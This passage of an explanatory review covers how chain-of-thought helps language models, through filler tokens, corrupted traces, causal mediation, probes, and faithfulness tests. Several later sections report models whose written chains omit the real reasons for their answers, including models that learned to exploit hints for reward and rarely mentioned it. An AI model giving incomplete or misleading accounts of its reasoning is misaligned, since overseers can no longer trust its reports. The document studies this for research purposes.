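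To pin down the estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate then fell from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes. This result depends mostly on the assumption, and nobody has tested whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks. Dropping the benchmarks that showed no variation in performance gives 9.2 minutes, but that probably underestimates the model, because it removes the tasks Astra does best on. Across all tasks, the data support little more than a lower bound of about eight minutes. For competition mathematics, where the suite had enough hard problems, the estimate of 24 minutes roughly agrees with the institute's.

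The individual scores are more informative than any single horizon. This table shows the percentage of answers each model got right without written steps.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Grid puzzles with a hidden rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
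| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Stories about false beliefs (Sally-Anne) | 59 | 99 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

In 2022, a chain of thought greatly improved PaLM's results on GSM8K. Astra solves 97% of GSM1k, a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, without a chain, so written steps can add very little. How much a chain helps with mathematics therefore depends partly on the model. Without writing, Astra still usually fails at Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver usually has to try a number, follow the consequences and sometimes go back.

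Part of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 may come from a difference in testing. Astra received a different instruction, to answer from immediate recall, which the team thought helped keep it from reasoning. The team doubts that this change affected the comparison much.

### Questions with several hops

An informal test, also from September 2026, better illustrates what Astra can do. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were given 24 prompts, at least 20 times each, and told to give the answer as their first token. Most of the prompts were multi-hop questions, in which each fact is needed to look up the next. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

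The answer to one prompt was the surname of the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. Another prompt involved a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The test varied how much work it took to identify the city.

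| How the prompt identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Only the added links differ between versions, so they must cause Astra's failures on the longer ones. A person who knew the facts could answer the last version in a couple of minutes, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't carry over to questions like this. Astra's 20% on that version may not reflect any successful reasoning, because most surnames have between four and ten letters and a model that guessed a plausible element would be right about one time in seven.

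The test's author wrote many of the questions specially for it, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers. Contamination therefore cannot be the whole reason Astra does better than Sol without a chain of thought. It could still have raised the institute's figure, since competition problems and their solutions circulate widely.

Better recall is harder to rule out. A model that retrieves rare facts in earlier layers has more layers left for the next link, and Sol may have failed some questions because it could not retrieve an airport's name early enough. Asking for each fact separately, also without a chain of thought, would help distinguish weak recall from difficulty combining facts, but the published results don't include that check. Results from the wider suite suggest that recall is only part of the explanation. Astra's biggest gains over GPT-5.5 were on grid puzzles and questions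 of cause and effect, which need few obscure facts, while it gained only ten points on crosswords, which need many.

Another possible explanation is Astra's reported design, in which some layers run more than once. This would give each pass more depth and more chances to retrieve information. Adding meaningless filler tokens to the prompt also raised Astra's no-CoT score on competition mathematics by up to 12 points, so that score is not a fixed ceiling.

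## Whether the content of the steps matters

Written steps give a model extra computation, a familiar format and intermediate results. Researchers can separate the effects of these by keeping the extra tokens and changing their content. If the gain in accuracy comes from extra computation, a row of dots should help about as much as real steps. If it comes from the format, steps that look right but contain errors should produce the same gain. If the model uses the intermediate results, wrong or irrelevant steps should lower its accuracy.

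### Dots, equations and late reasoning

The 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting included some of these tests. Wei and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt so that the model would produce a different kind of output. One version had only an equation before the answer. Another had a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. A third put the full reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

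| What the model writes before the answer | GSM8K | MAWPS (easier word problems) | Joining the last letters of words | Tracking coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| An equation | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Nothing, with the reasoning afterwards | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| A full chain of thought | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

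Reasoning placed after the answer didn't help on these tasks, so the model has to write the steps before answering, not just see good reasoning in the prompt. Writing only an equation gave about half the benefit of a full chain on the easier word problems but none on GSM8K, where the hard part is often finding the right equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. With an equation only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points and getting the sum wrong. With a full chain, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

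The result for dots is weaker evidence than it looks. A short equation usually has fewer characters than a chain of several sentences has tokens, so the dots probably gave LaMDA less extra computation than a real chain would have. LaMDA had also never learned to use dots, and a model trained to use them might do better.

### What a row of dots can compute

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on 3SUM, a problem that suits dots. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10, and so do the second digits. Both sums end in zero, so the answer is yes.

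One way to solve this in writing is to list the sums of all six pairs (11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90) and then look for a third string that brings one of them to zero. Here, adding 10 to 90 gives zero. None of the six sums depends on another, so a model can compute them all in parallel without writing any of them down.

Each dot adds a position to the text, with its own hidden state in every layer. In one layer, the model can collect a different pair of strings at each dot and add them. In the next, it can search the list at each dot for a string that completes the sum. At the last position, it can then check for a match at any of the dots, and a longer list requires more dots but the same number of layers.

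Without dots, the model has far fewer positions to compute with. Attention compares positions in pairs, but 3SUM involves triples of strings, and a list of 12 strings contains 220 triples. Pfau and colleagues' model, which had four layers and 34 million parameters, could learn the task with or without dots when the list had six strings. With 12 strings, it got every answer right with dots, but without them it got only 66% right, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps.

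To check that the model was using the dots to compute its answer, the researchers froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer could use 60% of them. On an easier version of the task, which a model can solve without dots, 2% of them were enough.

Dots can't replace a chain of thought when each step needs the result of the one before, as in tracking a ball under shuffled cups. Every dot enters the first layer as the same embedding, whatever the model has computed so far, so dots allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. A transformer with dots stays within TC0, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input's length.

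Even on 3SUM, the models had trouble learning to use the dots. When the training data contained only dots and final answers, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. The models had to learn to divide the work among 184 positions, and their only feedback was whether the final answer was right. They learned to use the dots when half of the training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs.

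Pfau and colleagues also tried another kind of written solution, in which the model checks the second digits of a triple only if the first digits add up to zero. Eight of nine models trained this way failed to use the dots, and the ninth barely needed them. In people's written reasoning, later steps usually depend on earlier ones as well, so ordinary text may teach a model very little about how to use filler tokens.

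### Filler in general language models

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave filler a better chance of helping by including it from the start of training. They added a special pause token to the vocabulary, inserted it at random places in the pretraining text and never trained the model to predict it. They then trained the model further on examples of each task (fine-tuning), with 10 or 50 pause tokens before every answer.

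A model with a billion parameters did better with pauses on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, which asks for the words in a passage that answer a question, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and came on fewer tasks. Adding dots to a standard model had no effect.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern for written steps, which help most with mathematics. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to pauses adding only width, as dots do, while a written chain also adds depth. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because written steps don't help models this small with GSM8K either.

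Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, which had no special training to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models do benefit without such training. Each model had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, either with no filler or after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots and lorem ipsum (printers' nonsense Latin) worked about as well as the numbers.

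Greenblatt tested whether filler helped Opus 4.5 only by changing how it interpreted the prompt, for example by suggesting that accuracy mattered. When he told the model that filler would follow and then left it out, the score was 45.8%, barely above the original. When he included filler but described it as "distractor tokens", the score was 51.1%. The improvement therefore came from the tokens themselves rather than the explanation in the prompt.

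Repeating the problem five times improved Opus 4.5's performance about as much as filler did. Repetition plausibly helps because each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes the start of a problem without access to the question at the end. In the second copy, every position can attend to the whole problem. For weaker models, repeats generally worked better than filler.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gained nothing from either method. On randomly generated arithmetic, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem but fell to 31.8% with filler. However, GPT-6 Astra later gained up to 12 points from filler on competition mathematics, which suggests that the ability to benefit from filler is not limited to one company's models.

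These gains are compatible with the theory, because even a mostly serial problem can have parts that a model can work on in parallel, such as the separate brackets of a long expression. Both of Greenblatt's datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and it is unclear from the results whether filler helps with any other part of the problems.

The gains are also small next to those from a real chain of thought. On the same competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 90.6% right when it could reason with up to 12,000 tokens. That is 45 points higher than when it answered immediately, while filler added about 6 points. More filler did not help, since counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300. Opus 4.5 was presumably trained far more to use written steps than to use filler, so these results don't show how much filler could ever contribute. But extra parallel computation is unlikely to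 explain most of the gain from chain of thought in this model.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Steps that have the right form but are wrong are a less extreme case than meaningless tokens. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) put such steps into the worked examples of a prompt in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister had than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

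OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 15.4% on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt had no reasoning, 48.5% when they had valid reasoning, and 39.5% when they had invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that the invalid examples kept more than 80% of the performance of the valid ones. They kept about 73% of the gain over no reasoning, which is still surprisingly high.

Other changes lowered accuracy more. When the steps were in the wrong order, it fell to 23.1%. When they were about different people and numbers from those in the question, it fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers checked, the model had copied this pattern and written about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs.

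The experiment changed only the examples, not the steps the model wrote for itself, so it doesn't show that correct reasoning is unimportant. After invalid examples, InstructGPT still wrote sensible solutions, and when its final answer was right, its steps were almost always valid too. The examples mainly prompted the model to write relevant steps in order. It had already learned how to do the arithmetic in pretraining. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a Google model already trained on chains of thought for such tasks.

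The content of an example matters more if the model copies it. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes copy intermediate steps, and even the conclusion, from an example that shares a lot of wording with the new question but has a different structure.

Wang and colleagues' invalid examples still ended with the right answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines a similar problem in studies that damage parts of a chain to see which matter. The last sentence of a GSM8K chain often states the answer, so damaging it may lower accuracy by removing the answer rather than by interrupting a calculation. The paper tests this by deleting that sentence or by putting a wrong answer after correct steps.

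### Wrong traces in the training data

A stricter test is to train a model on irrelevant steps, so that it learns to write them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the squares with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each time A* adds a square to its list of candidates or finishes with one, it prints a line, producing a trace of the search that a program can check line by line.

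The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models were trained on solutions alone, some on the correct trace followed by the solution, and some on a swapped trace, taken from a different maze, followed by the correct solution. On mazes without loops, the solution-only models found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on swapped traces. On cave-like mazes with loops, a model trained on swapped traces found a valid path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for one trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

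So most of the benefit of traces in this task did not depend on whether they came from the right maze. There are at least two possible explanations. The trace gives the model thousands of extra positions, which it might use like Pfau's dots. Traces from other mazes also contain general information about grids, such as which squares are next to each other, and learning to predict them might improve the model. Training a model with equally long sequences of dots in place of traces would help separate these explanations.

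With a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when a small share of the traces were swapped in from other mazes, recovered as that share grew, and finally matched or exceeded the accuracy with all-correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than meaningful. But the initial drop suggests that models do use a trace's content when it is usually reliable, since otherwise a few wrong traces would not lower accuracy. A model that sees only irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content.

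The paper also argues that correct answers and valid traces are only loosely connected, even in models trained on correct traces. This holds for unfamiliar problems. When the search took longer than any in training, only about half of the correct solutions came with a valid trace, but on familiar mazes without loops, 97.7% did. The test is strict, since a single bad line makes the whole trace invalid.

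Reinforcement learning did not reliably strengthen the link between valid traces and correct answers. It raised the swapped model's accuracy on mazes without loops from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model's traces remained invalid. In a model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy on mazes without loops from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. Rewarding only the answer evidently left the models free to write traces that did not follow the algorithm. Those traces might still have carried useful information in a form the checker did not recognise.

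### Why corrupted mathematics gives a different result

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran a similar experiment with a much larger model and long chains of thought in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, to imitate 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same company. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the chains. The scores are averages over four sets of competition and other difficult problems.

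| Chains used for training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct chains | 66.3 |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
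| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

They conclude that the structure of a chain matters for learning and the details of its steps matter little. The evidence about structure is strong. When steps were replaced with coherent steps from other problems, the chains stayed about as long, but training on them left the model worse than it was before training. Models trained on disordered chains wrote long answers full of words like "alternatively", often without having tried a first approach. Writing more tokens in a familiar style was clearly not enough to improve performance.

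The claim about details is less secure, because a model can still learn the correct digits when only some are randomized. If 70% of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, since the random digit is sometimes the same, while each of the other nine digits appears only 7% of the time. When every digit is random, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, and the model can't learn it. The sudden drop from 62.0% to 2.7% fits this explanation well.

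Small differences in the table also mean little, because one of the four test sets has only 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average. For example, removing 20% of the sentences with words like "wait" lowered the average slightly more than removing all of them did, to 62.3%.

Irrelevant steps ruined the mathematics model but not the maze models, probably in part because the tasks differ. The maze models could apparently find a path using computation that never appeared in the trace, and they had hundreds of thousands of examples from which to learn how. A model solving a competition problem more often needs a particular number or equation that it has just worked out, and 4,618 examples are unlikely to teach it another method. Pretraining doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar maze results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a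 pretrained model.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) supports this account for multi-step arithmetic. The study used probes, small classifiers trained to read a value from a model's hidden states. For each variable in a problem, the probes became more accurate a few tokens before its value appeared in the text. The models therefore seem to have calculated the values as they wrote, rather than finishing the calculation before writing an explanation. Probes can't show whether later steps depend on the written value. Testing that requires changing the value and checking whether the answer changes.

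### Learned patterns and unfamiliar problems

Steps can have meaningful content and still come from a pattern the model has memorised. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought mostly reproduces the kinds of reasoning found in the training data. They trained small models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment that let them control everything the models had seen, and then tested them on tasks, chain lengths and prompt formats that differed from the training data. The models' reasoning broke down as these differences grew, and Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

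Findings from a small model trained on only one artificial world may not apply to large language models. The small model has few patterns to combine, while a large language model has seen many kinds of problems and many ways of solving them. Filler tokens show the risk of extrapolating from weak models, because GPT-3.5 could not use them at all and Opus 4.5 can. A controlled environment is still useful, since nobody can say exactly what is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

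Larger models still have this problem to some extent. Qwen3-32B's failures on the 60-way puzzle, with the full rules in its prompt, look more like trouble with an unfamiliar procedure than a lack of computation. But a model may still need written steps to solve problems that resemble its training data, even if it can't write useful steps for other problems.

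## Whether the answer depends on the chain the model wrote

Training a mathematics model to write irrelevant steps ruined its performance, which suggests that such a model depends on the content of its steps. A more direct test doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers let a trained model write its own chain, edit it, and check whether the answer changes.

These experiments are also relevant to faithfulness, the degree to which a written chain reflects what determined the answer. Dependence can occur without faithfulness, and vice versa. A model may rely on every step of a chain that leaves out an important reason, or it may accurately explain an answer it would have given without the chain.

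### Two routes from question to answer

A model can attend to both the question and the chain when it produces its answer, so the question can influence the answer by two routes:

question → chain → answer

question → answer

If all the influence took the direct route, the chain would make no difference to the answer. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, measures how much influence takes each route. For reasoning models, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth element to the diagram, because these models write a long thinking text before the explanation that accompanies their answer.

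In an invented example, a model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 2. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10". If the shop starts with 5 boxes instead, the model writes "5 × 4 = 20, 20 − 2 = 18". An experimenter can pair either question with either chain and measure how often the model answers 10.

| Question | Chain | Chance of answering 10 |
|---|---|---|
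| 3 boxes | for 3 boxes | 95% |
| 5 boxes | for 5 boxes | 5% |
| 5 boxes | for 3 boxes | 80% |
| 3 boxes | for 5 boxes | 35% |

Write Y(q, c) for the chance of answering 10 given question q and chain c. Let q₀ and c₀ be the original question and its chain, and q₁ and c₁ the changed ones. Then

total effect = Y(q₀, c₀) − Y(q₁, c₁) = 95 − 5 = 90 points

direct effect = Y(q₀, c₀) − Y(q₁, c₀) = 95 − 80 = 15 points

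indirect effect = Y(q₀, c₀) − Y(q₀, c₁) = 95 − 35 = 60 points

Most of the influence in this example passes through the chain. The direct and indirect effects add up to 75 points instead of 90 because, when only the question or only the chain changes, the other still makes 10 more likely.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this method to twelve models, using accuracy as the outcome. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. They replaced Vulcan with Neptune, which reverses the answer, then gave the model one version of the question with the chain for the other.

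On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points from 70% when it received the chain for an altered problem, but by only 1 point when the problem changed and the chain stayed the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 21 points from 81% when the chain changed. It often treated the substituted steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. A small drop from changing the chain (a small indirect effect) can therefore mean that a model checks its chain, and GPT-4 still used written steps to recover.

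Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect shrank as problems got longer. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step ones. They interpret this as lower faithfulness in longer chains. But the drop may partly reflect the model's lower starting accuracy on harder problems, which limits how far its accuracy can fall.

### Cutting, damaging and rewording a chain

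A year earlier, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had run simpler tests on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They used eight multiple-choice tasks, on which the model's chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If restoring more sentences no longer changes the answer, the model has probably already settled on it.

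The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and two other sets of school science questions.

In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across tasks, the results largely matched those from cutting chains short.

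Lanham and colleagues also had a model that hadn't seen the question reword the chains. Accuracy barely changed, so the original model was probably not storing useful information in its exact wording. Like most models of its time, it also gained nothing from filler tokens.

The frequency with which a chain changes the answer poorly predicts how much it improves accuracy. Among the tasks tested, the model's answers depended on the chain second most, after AQuA, on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam. Accuracy on LogiQA rose by only one percentage point, so the chain must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

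Models relied on the chain more when the problem was harder for them. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models of every size relied on the chain more when there were more numbers to add. Larger models relied on it less for the same problem, probably because they can do more of these problems in a single pass.

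### Answers settled before the chain

If a model can answer in one pass, its hidden states should contain the answer before it writes any steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five small open models on four tasks with two possible answers each. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden state just before the chain began. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

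The probes scored at least 0.98 on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, where chains mostly added little. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where chains helped most, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. The models apparently worked out many of their logical deduction answers while writing the chain.

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states as the model wrote, a technique called steering. This reversed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. When they steered one model towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew its conclusion from that. Other chains contained true facts but ended with an answer that didn't follow from them.

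The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself instead of on an earlier decision. It had little effect on the one reasoning model tested. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain often justified the new decision.

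Even when a model can answer without the chain, the chain can still change its answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading chain, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Throughout the chains, they compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well another model could predict it from the text so far. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe did well almost immediately, and the other model caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together.

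The measure was the gap between the rates at which the two predictions improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the benchmarks differed less, with a gap of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains show the difference. Asked what people meant by "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given the model's final choice a probability above 90% from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

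Many chains also continue after the answer is settled. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of its performance. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens while again keeping 97% of performance, so the hard questions, which did need a chain, apparently didn't need all of it.

A successful probe does not prove that the model has made a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined chains in which the model considered a wrong candidate before reaching the right one. Just before the model named the wrong candidate, their probes could identify that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to guessing. A probe may therefore detect the next word rather than a conclusion. In a separate test on MMLU with a reasoning model,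 however, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate, so this finding does not refute the MMLU result of Boppana and colleagues.

It also helps to check what the model would answer if interrupted partway through the chain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that this answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of the chain, even though probes could read information about carried digits from the hidden states. A model can also settle on a wrong answer, so *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point when the model's preference becomes stable, whether or not the answer is correct.

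### Which sentences steer the rest

When a model needs a chain, some sentences in it matter far more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

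For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point. They kept only replacements that differed enough in meaning, and defined

importance of S = D( answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a model answers 20 in 90% of runs and 19 in the other 10% when it keeps a sentence, but splits evenly when it replaces it. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the split had stayed the same, it would be zero.

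Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that retracted an earlier step, had the most influence by this measure, and calculations had less. When the researchers instead interrupted the chain and demanded an answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done, calculations appeared to matter most.

One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, helps explain the difference. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Once the model has written a plan to multiply five by four, it will almost certainly write 20, so replacing the multiplication changes little. A plan to check the leading digit could change the result. But that plan can't help if the model is interrupted before carrying it out, so the interruption test counts the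 calculation as the important step.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measured how each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that resampling can make an idea seem unimportant because the model often writes the removed idea again a few sentences later. The paper therefore measures what happens when the idea stays out of the whole chain.

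### Reasons the chain leaves out

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the chain. They alter it in a way known to influence the answer, then check whether that influence appears in the chain. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their chains contained other reasons.

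Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer and information the model should not have had. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Rewarding correct answers in training raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

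Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Whether one checks the thinking text or the visible answer makes an even larger difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its visible answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

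Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave out the hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. They measured the hint's indirect effect by giving the model the question without the hint, together with a chain it had written after seeing the hint. Even when that chain never mentioned the hint, it made the hinted answer more likely. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this held for all three small models and all three datasets in their main experiment. They call such chains incomplete rather than unfaithful.

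A positive indirect effect shows that influence on the answer passed through the chain, but not that the chain gave the real reasons for the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to try option B first, and the model then confirms B with a calculation it could not have done in one pass. The model needed the calculation to reach the correct answer, but the chain leaves out why it tried B first. A hint could also lead the model to invent a false premise, which then makes it more likely to answer B. The indirect effect would be positive in both cases.

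Zaman and Srivastava also found that repeated sampling often produced a chain that mentioned the professor. For one model, the chance of getting at least one such chain in 16 attempts was close to 90%. Repeated sampling helped little when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, so limited space doesn't seem to explain every omission. Someone who reads only one chain would also miss anything mentioned only in the others.

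Omissions also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, where the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, with the explanation that such a comparison is meaningless between continents.

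A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a wider bias towards yes or no. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Changing the order of the names might also change which facts a model recalls, so some of these cases may involve inconsistent recall instead of a justification for an answer already chosen. Probes detected some trace of the bias before the reasoning began, which favours the explanation that the model had already chosen its answer.

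Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with its poor result on hints because the two rates have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that a hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, and the model shows no such inconsistency on most of them. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary chains that leave out something important.

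## How much of the gain comes from training and repeated sampling

Reasoning models write longer chains than the models of 2022, but they have also been trained with reinforcement learning and use far more computation on each question. In addition, users can run any model many times and keep the best answer. All of this may have contributed when a reasoning model beats an older one, so the two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the written chain.

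### The RLVR update

For each problem, RLVR samples a group of chains, often 8 or 16, and gives each a reward of 1 for a right final answer or 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, a chain's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled. If two of eight chains are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then changes the weights to increase the average, over the tokens in the group, of

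min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

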